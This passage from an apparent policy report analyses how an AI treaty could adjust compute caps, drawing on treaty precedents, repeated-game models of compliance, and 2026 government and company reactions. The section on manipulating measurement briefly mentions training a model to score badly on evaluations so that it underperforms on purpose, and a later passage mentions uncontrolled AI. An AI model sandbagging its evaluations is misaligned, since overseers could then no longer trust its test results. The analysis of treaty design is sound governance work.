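The power to tighten limits by adjustment applies only to chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members of an AI treaty that copied this rule could quickly lower its cap on training compute, but they would need an amendment to cover the compute used to run trained models. The drafters should therefore list every quantity they might later need to limit, even if some limits start out very loose.

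Requiring separate majorities would not prevent vetoes either. If the group of leading AI powers included only the United States and China, a majority of that group would require both, so each could block a decision.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions. The governments that negotiated the deal wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke it, but under the Council's ordinary rules any of the five permanent members could have vetoed this. As Just Security explains, they therefore designed a procedure that nobody could block, known as "snapback". The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) sets out the steps:

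1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance by another participant.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The notifying state can stop the process by reporting that the problem has been resolved.

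Under this procedure, a permanent member that wants sanctions can veto the resolution to keep them lifted, but one that opposes sanctions cannot use its veto to stop them from returning. A participant's stated belief is enough to trigger the procedure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors Iran's programme, but it does not have to make a finding first.

States disagreed about who counted as a participant. The United States had left the deal in May 2018 but tried to start the procedure on 20 August 2020. It argued, in a letter published by the United Nations (2020), that the resolution gave it a fixed right to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* notes that the resolution did not cover a government that had stopped carrying out its side of the deal. Every Council member except the United States and the Dominican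 Republic thought the United States had lost the right, according to Just Security (2020). Those members did not treat the sanctions as restored.

Britain, France and Germany tried to trigger the snapback on 28 August 2025, with a stronger claim to be participants. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), their evidence included an enriched uranium stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms, over 40 times the limit. They had offered to extend the deal if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They had to act before 18 October, when the resolution and the snapback procedure would expire.

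China, Iran and Russia called the notification "null and void" in a letter of 2 September. They argued that the three European states had broken the deal themselves by keeping some sanctions, and had skipped earlier steps for resolving disputes. According to a separate letter published by the United Nations (2025), the process had to begin with the deal's own dispute procedure. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records Britain's reply that the resolution required only a participant's notification.

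On 19 September, the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A Chinese and Russian proposal to delay the decision by six months failed by the same margin on 26 September. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

The legal procedure worked as written, in 30 days and despite opposition from Russia and China, both permanent members of the Council. But the two countries still deny that it took effect, and they can use the Council's ordinary rules to obstruct enforcement. In September 2026 the committee meant to oversee the sanctions had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Russia and China had also rejected eight proposed experts for the panel meant to report violations, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's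 mandate.

The procedure also did not restore the evidence that inspectors had lost. The IAEA has been unable to verify what happened to Iran's uranium since Israel and the United States struck the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Iran's last known stockpile of uranium enriched to up to 60% was 440.9 kilograms.

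An AI agreement that rules out vetoes on an adjustment should also rule them out for the inspectors, budgets and committees that enforce the adjustment. The parties could appoint the inspectors and committee members when they sign and keep them in their posts until a vote replaces them.

### The EU carbon market's reserve

The European Union's carbon market has an adjustment clause that takes effect without anyone having to decide that its trigger has been met. Companies in the market need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Since January 2019, a rule called the Market Stability Reserve has adjusted the number of permits that governments auction.

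Each year, companies report their emissions, and accredited independent verifiers check the reports. The European Commission uses these data and its own permit records to publish the total number of permits in circulation. If the total exceeds 833 million, the rule holds permits back from auctions over the 12 months from September. If the total is below 400 million, the rule releases 100 million permits from the reserve.

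The rule has worked as written. At the end of 2023, for example, the total was about 1.11 billion permits, so the Commission applied the standard rate of 24% and announced that about 267 million permits would go into the reserve. No government had to vote on that adjustment. Permit prices rose from less than €10 in 2017 to about €100 in February 2023, though stricter climate targets and the energy crisis also contributed.

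Legislators have nevertheless changed the rule. They doubled the rate from 12% to 24% before the reserve began operating, and in 2023 they removed a sudden jump at the upper threshold. Under the earlier formula, the reserve would have taken about 200 million permits off the market if the total was just above 833 million, but none if it was just below. The revised rule removes only the excess over 833 million until the total reaches 1,096 million, where the excess equals 24% of the total.

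A compute clause could avoid the same jump by lowering the cap gradually as the measured value moved further past the trigger. The parties would have less reason to dispute whether the value was 1.9 or 2.0, because a small measurement error would change the cap only slightly.

### How far the precedents carry over to AI

AI changes faster than anything these rules regulated. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, effective compute at an unchanged cap grows by a factor of 3^(*d*/365) in *d* days. The table applies this formula to the time each procedure took. For the Montreal Protocol, that time includes the six months' notice and the time until the 1990 adjustment took effect, but not the expert review that came before.

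| Precedent | Trigger | Who confirmed it | Time counted | Effective compute at an unchanged cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London treaty, guns | A country had not agreed to the limit by a set date | Nobody needed to, since Japan replied | None after the deadline | 1 times |
| London treaty, tonnage | An outside country exceeded the limit | The parties, from reports and Japan's silence | 145 days from the request for assurances | 1.5 times |
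| Montreal Protocol | A scientific review, then a decision by the members | Expert panels | At least 14 months | 3.7 times |
| Resolution 2231 | A participant reported serious non-performance | The notifying states, using IAEA findings | 30 days | 1.1 times |
| EU carbon market | A published total crossed a set level | Accredited verifiers and the Commission | Eight months from the end of the measured year | 2.1 times |

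The Montreal procedure is therefore too slow for an urgent change to a compute cap, although members could shorten the notice periods. It is still a good model for reviewing the formula every year or two. Its main attraction for AI is that a country can't escape an adjustment by declining to ratify it.

The quality of the carbon market's data matters more than the market's speed. Its verifiers measure emissions by established methods, and the Commission's records show how many permits exist. Estimates of training efficiency are far less consistent. A count of declared chips would be a better basis for an automatic rule, even though it would miss hidden chips.

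All the precedents reduce a complicated question to an event that leaves a clear record, such as a letter, a vote or a published total, but the event doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Japan's refusal to accept a limit on guns was easy to confirm but revealed little about the ships it would build, and the notification about Iran started the 30 days whether or not other states accepted the evidence. An AI clause has to accept the same limitation. The parties could argue for months if the trigger were METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled, whereas with a signed finding by a named body they would at least know the date on which the limit had to change.

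Hull's argument about Japan's silence applies particularly well to AI agreements. An agreement could provide that a trigger counts as met if a party does not let evaluators test a model or inspectors visit a site within, say, 14 days of a request. Companies and governments would then gain nothing by hiding evidence. The rule would have to limit what inspectors could request, because otherwise a rival could demand access to a military site to provoke a refusal.

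Snapback is fast enough for AI, and its reversed vote would be useful after a cap had been raised. Any party that saw new evidence of danger could give notice, and the old cap would return in 30 days unless the others voted to keep the higher one. But in the Iranian case, only Iran was under the nuclear limits, so the European states gave up little when they acted. A lower compute cap would also bind the country that gave notice, which would discourage frivolous notices from the leader in AI. A country that was behind might still give notice just to slow the leader down.

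Requiring a technical body to support the notice would make such abuse harder, provided neither rival controlled the body. The parties would still have to decide what happens when the United States and China disagree about its finding. Under the Scher draft, either country can end an emergency cut on its own by letting it lapse after 30 days. If the cut instead stayed in force until both agreed to lift it, either country could prolong it on its own.

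## Whether parties stay in once the limit moves

An adjustment clause is stable if every party would rather comply than cheat or leave at three times: before the trigger occurs, when it occurs, and after the limit has moved. Good inspectors and a clear procedure help, but a party that would gain enough by breaking the new limit may break it anyway.

### When compliance pays

A simple repeated game can model a party's choice between complying and cheating. A party that complies gets a benefit *b* in every period. A party that cheats gets *d* in every period until it is caught, and nothing after that. The others detect cheating with probability *q* per period. Parties discount later benefits by a factor δ per period, so if δ = 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90% of the same benefit now.

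Complying forever is worth *b*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *d* now and continues into the next period with probability 1 − *q*, so it is worth *d*/(1 − δ(1 − *q*)). Compliance is at least as good if

*d*/*b* ≤ 1 + δ*q*/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3, the right-hand side is 3.7, so a party will comply even if cheating yields more than three times as much per period. If *q* is 0.05, the right-hand side is only 1.45. If each period is a year, cheating lasts about three years on average when *q* is 0.3 and 20 years when it is 0.05.

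A capability trigger can make all three quantities worse. It fires when models have just gained a powerful capability, so *d* probably rises. The lower limit reduces *b* for the parties that obey it. A lower compute cap also lets a party cheat with a smaller cluster, which inspectors are less likely to find, so *q* falls. The table gives an example with invented payoffs.

| Stage | *b* | *d* | *d*/*b* | *q* | Highest *d*/*b* for compliance | Does compliance pay? |
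|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trigger | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 3.7 | Yes |
| When the trigger occurs | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | Yes |
| After the cap falls | 0.9 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | No |

To keep the party in the agreement after the cap falls, *q* would have to be about 0.26. The parties should therefore improve their inspections before then, while everyone still has a reason to cooperate.

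In the game, the punishment is severe because a cheat gets nothing after detection. If the agreement collapsed and the cheat still got half of *b* in every later period, the bound at *q* = 0.3 would drop from 3.7 to 2.35. The game also assumes that the agreement would otherwise last forever. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, study negotiations in which one government may lose office, and cite the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal as recent cases where successors might not honour what a government signed. If there is a 20% chance each year that the agreement ends for such a reason and leaves every party with nothing, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The bound at *q* = 0.3 then falls to 1.77, because a party that expects the agreement to collapse soon has much less to lose by cheating.

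### When one party could win outright

The largest omission is that cheating might bring a permanent advantage before anyone can respond. Aarne and Petrie model this possibility for two powers. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and assume that detected cheating leads to an unrestricted race. *U* is the value of winning that race, *p* is the chance that it ends in catastrophe for both, and *w* is the first cheat's chance of winning if it doesn't. Losing the race is worth 0, the same as catastrophe. Compliance pays if

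*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation (*U* = 1.5) and the risk of catastrophe is 10% (*p* = 0.1), a side gains by cheating only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would keep the chance well below that. But if winning were worth twice as much as cooperation, a 56% chance would be enough. The risk of catastrophe would then have to rise to about a third to bring the required chance back to about 75%.

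If the risk *p* is high enough, racing is never worthwhile, however good the odds of winning. Aarne and Petrie give this condition as *p* > 1/*U*, but their inequality implies *p* > 1 − 1/*U*. With *U* = 1.5, the risk must therefore exceed 33%, not 67%, so the agreement is easier to sustain than their formula suggests.

Other simplifications have the opposite effect. Aarne and Petrie recognise that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than to an uncontrolled AI, which makes racing more tempting. The model also treats every violation as the end of the agreement, whereas real violations range from a refused inspection to a secret data centre. After a small violation, the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust, although the other parties would still wonder what else it was hiding.

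How the parties enforce a cut affects what happens if it fails. If they only verify compliance, each side keeps chips that it could redirect to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapses. The resulting race would be sudden and dangerous, though fear of it is a reason not to start one. If the chips themselves block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a state that got around the block would have a larger advantage because its rivals would still be bound.

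### Racing to finish before the trigger

A developer that expects a lower cap has a reason to finish its largest training run before the cap drops. This may be legal, so better detection would not prevent it.

If a clause cuts the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP with 30 days' notice, a developer with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the cut, at MIRI's assumed speed per chip. That is well above the new cap. With six months' notice, the developer could reach the old cap. Freezing new large runs from the day of the notice would prevent this, and so would applying the new cap to runs already in progress. The second rule would waste some computation when it stopped a run, but it would give developers less reason to start one in a hurry. If the cap fell by a few per cent each month, developers would also gain much less by finishing just before a cut.

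A capability trigger creates a different race, in which developers compete to cross the threshold first. If the clause freezes every developer at its current level, the first to cross keeps the strongest model and its competitors can't catch up. The clause can remove most of this advantage by also stopping work on the model that crossed the threshold, as Scholefield and colleagues' pause rule does, and by forbidding the developer from using that model to help build others.

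### Manipulating the measurement

A party can also avoid an adjustment by distorting the evidence for it, for example by training a model to do badly in tests. The stability condition applies here too, with *q* as the chance that someone exposes the manipulation. If a second evaluation team raised *q* from 0.05 to 0.3, the gain from manipulation could be about two and a half times as large before the party would choose to manipulate.

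If a party caught manipulating a test faced only the cut that an honest test would have produced, it would have gained time and lost nothing. The clause could treat manipulation as proof that the trigger has been met and impose a deeper cut on the party responsible. But the parties would need good evidence that a low score was deliberate, because an honest evaluator can also get one.

Some manipulation would happen after the trigger. Aarne and Petrie warn that where chips enforce an updatable rule, a state could delay its updates until the others had installed theirs. It might also claim that chips it had moved to a secret data centre were lost in transit. Members of the group that approves updates could secretly extend the old rules for themselves after agreeing to stricter ones. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything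 it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. The technical details still need research.

### Unequal costs for the leader and the follower

The same limit can burden one party much more than another. A common cap above anything the follower can afford to train holds back only the leader. Cutting both sides' computing capacity by the same percentage would preserve the leader's advantage. If a leader with 100,000 chips and a follower with 50,000 each switched off half, the ratio would still be two to one. A limit of 40,000 chips each would make them equal. The leader is more likely to accept the percentage cut, and the follower the common limit.

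Aarne and Petrie's model gives an idea of how much the follower might have to concede. With their values for *U* and *p*, a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing. An equal agreement is worth 1, so the follower would have to concede enough to make it worth at least 8% more to the leader. If the leader put the risk of catastrophe at 17% instead of 10%, it would accept the equal agreement.

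Observers disagree about the size of the American lead. Amodei put it at no more than six to 12 months over Chinese models in most cases, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a 60-day wait delayed only American companies, and by the full 60 days, it would use up at least a sixth of that lead. A 90-day wait could use up half under the same conditions. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei's estimate, particularly in the ability to push the frontier forward instead of following it, and that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, also thinks the United States is ahead, but he said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

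### States outside the agreement

Even if all the parties comply, a state that never joined may catch up with them. Threats from outside an agreement have ended one before. In 2002, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its agreement with Russia to limit defences against long-range missiles. As Finke recounts, President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles.

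Finke's withdrawal clause requires four months' notice. It is designed for a case in which a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the compute cap and begins to build a data centre for them. The parties would need to be free of the cap soon enough to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but Finke bases the notice period on one frontier facility that took only about four.

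The calculation leaves no margin. Let *B* be the time the outsider needs to build, *L* the time before the parties notice, and *N* the notice period. If the parties already have enough chips, they can start an unrestricted run no later than the outsider only if

*N* ≤ *B* − *L*

With *B* at four months, a four-month notice period works only if the parties detect construction on the first day. If they detect it after two months, the notice period can be at most two months, or ten months for a site that takes 12 months to build. Both construction times are Epoch AI figures from 2026, and Finke accepts that future data centres may be built faster. The parties' better training methods might let them start a little later and still finish first.

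The right notice period also depends on the cap. At MIRI's assumed speed, an outsider that wanted to complete a run in four months would need about 95,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 95 to reach 10²⁴. Under the lower cap, the outsider would not have to build a data centre, so the parties could not base the notice period on construction times and would need to track chip sales to outsiders instead.

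A longer notice period has advantages too. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the right to withdraw as insurance that makes states more willing to join, and explains that a long notice period discourages sudden, opportunistic departures. The wait can also give others time to persuade a state to stay. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It announced its departure again in 2003.

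Four months' notice of withdrawal is fairly short by the standards of older treaties. Finke puts it at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, required three months, and the Paris Agreement requires a year.

Withdrawing completely is a drastic response to an outsider's progress. A clause could instead let the parties raise the cap just enough to match the outsider, as the London naval treaty did for battleships, while inspections and other limits continued. The parties could also prevent the problem by persuading potential rivals to join, and Finke expects them to try.

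### Automatic clauses or renegotiation

An automatic clause is credible because the party that loses by an adjustment can't withhold consent at the last moment. Its weakness is that it also makes adjustments based on mistakes. Suppose cheating yields twice the benefit of complying, a ratio safely below the bound of 3.7 at *q* = 0.3. If a bad estimate then lowers the cap enough to halve *b*, the ratio rises to 4, which is above the bound, and the mistake has given the party a reason to break the agreement.

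Renegotiation can correct mistakes, and there is evidence that states value this. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that an agreement with an end date can be a stronger commitment than a permanent one if nobody can predict how the agreement's gains will change. The evidence includes a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, about 60% of which faced this kind of uncertainty. An earlier paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested a random sample of agreements and found that states use end dates more when they face greater uncertainty or are more averse to risk, and less when end dates are more burdensome.

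Under the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, coffee exporters accepted quotas to raise and stabilise the price, but disagreed about how to divide them. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant shares, while many African exporters expected their own production to grow quickly. The agreement's limited term let both sides accept the first quotas, because they could negotiate new ones later. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the 1962 agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 one. Koremenos credits the series of agreements with about 25 years of cooperation.

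AI negotiators face similar uncertainty about who will gain, but they have less time. Coffee exporters waited six years for the first change, and over six years better training methods would probably make a fixed compute cap almost meaningless. A state could also gain a decisive advantage by breaking an AI agreement, whereas a coffee exporter could not put its competitors permanently out of business with one good harvest. The wider evidence mainly shows which terms states chose, and it is less informative about whether those terms would restrain a state with that much to gain.

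Measurement is a further problem. *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, an earlier study of flexible agreements, finds that renegotiation is less attractive when noise, or variation in results, makes it harder to learn how an agreement is working. Estimates of AI training efficiency are very noisy, so after two years the parties might still disagree about whether a cap had become too strict or too loose.

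An end date can also weaken compliance just before it arrives. In the repeated game, a party with no future benefits to lose will cheat whenever *d* exceeds *b*. A series of short agreements avoids this only if the parties expect to renew them.

Renegotiation also invites hold-up, in which a party refuses to agree until the others make concessions. How much it can extract depends on what happens if the talks fail. Under Finke's proposal the limit would end, so a party that wants to race can wait, whereas the Scher draft would continue the halt, which lets a party that wants to keep it wait instead. Aarne and Petrie describe a possible compromise for chips with updatable rules. If the approvers couldn't agree on a new version, the chips would revert to baseline rules that still allowed small computations and perhaps most uses other than research. Daily services could then continue during the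 talks, so nobody could threaten to shut down every chip. However, the baseline would be hard to build into early versions, and major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

The best design probably combines automatic adjustment with human decisions. A formula could adjust the limit in small, frequent steps within fixed bounds, and the parties could renegotiate the formula every year or two. If they failed to agree, the existing formula would keep running for a limited time. Large cuts would need a finding by a named body, since a mistaken one could lead a party to withdraw.

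### How governments and companies reacted in 2026

Public statements in 2026 suggest that the conditions for a stable agreement were poor. On 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies and governments to slow development together. Trump rejected the idea within days and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also dismissed the companies' warnings as a hoax.

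In Aarne and Petrie's model, Trump was saying that *U* is high and *p* is low. With *U* = 2 and *p* = 0.05, a party would gain by cheating if it had more than about a 53% chance of winning. Trump's remarks may not show what his government would do in negotiations, and later that month he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies and agreed to a dialogue with China. McGuire thought those limited results might be close to the most that the US-China relationship could support.

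The Chinese government objected to Amodei's essay for a different reason. He wanted to cooperate with China on pacing but keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to it. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, as The Korea Times reported in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Neither response rules out a limit that applies equally to both countries. But continued chip controls are an obvious concession for an American government to demand in return for giving up part of its lead, and China is likely to resist them.

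Agreements between companies also face a legal obstacle. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", which they argue reduces the value of their subscriptions, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their evidence includes the other chief executives' public replies to Amodei on the day his essay appeared, and the open letter that AI company employees signed in July.

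It is far from clear that public expressions of support amount to an agreement, but a private clause requiring several companies to slow down at the same trigger would look much more like one. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin work, according to the Los Angeles Times. A clause imposed by law would largely avoid the problem. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, instead told companies frightened by their own models to slow down without asking anyone else's permission.

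Anthropic has since done this to some extent. Besides delaying pre-training by at least six weeks, it has paused the general release of new frontier models, Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. Amodei hopes such steps will start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good practices to attract staff and customers. If they do, restraint could raise *b* even without an agreement. thezvi objects that a leading company also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

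Investors did not obviously punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, WPXI reports. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. Anthropic also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The post's author believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

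Like OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay was voluntary, so it is little evidence that a developer would obey an adjustment clause.
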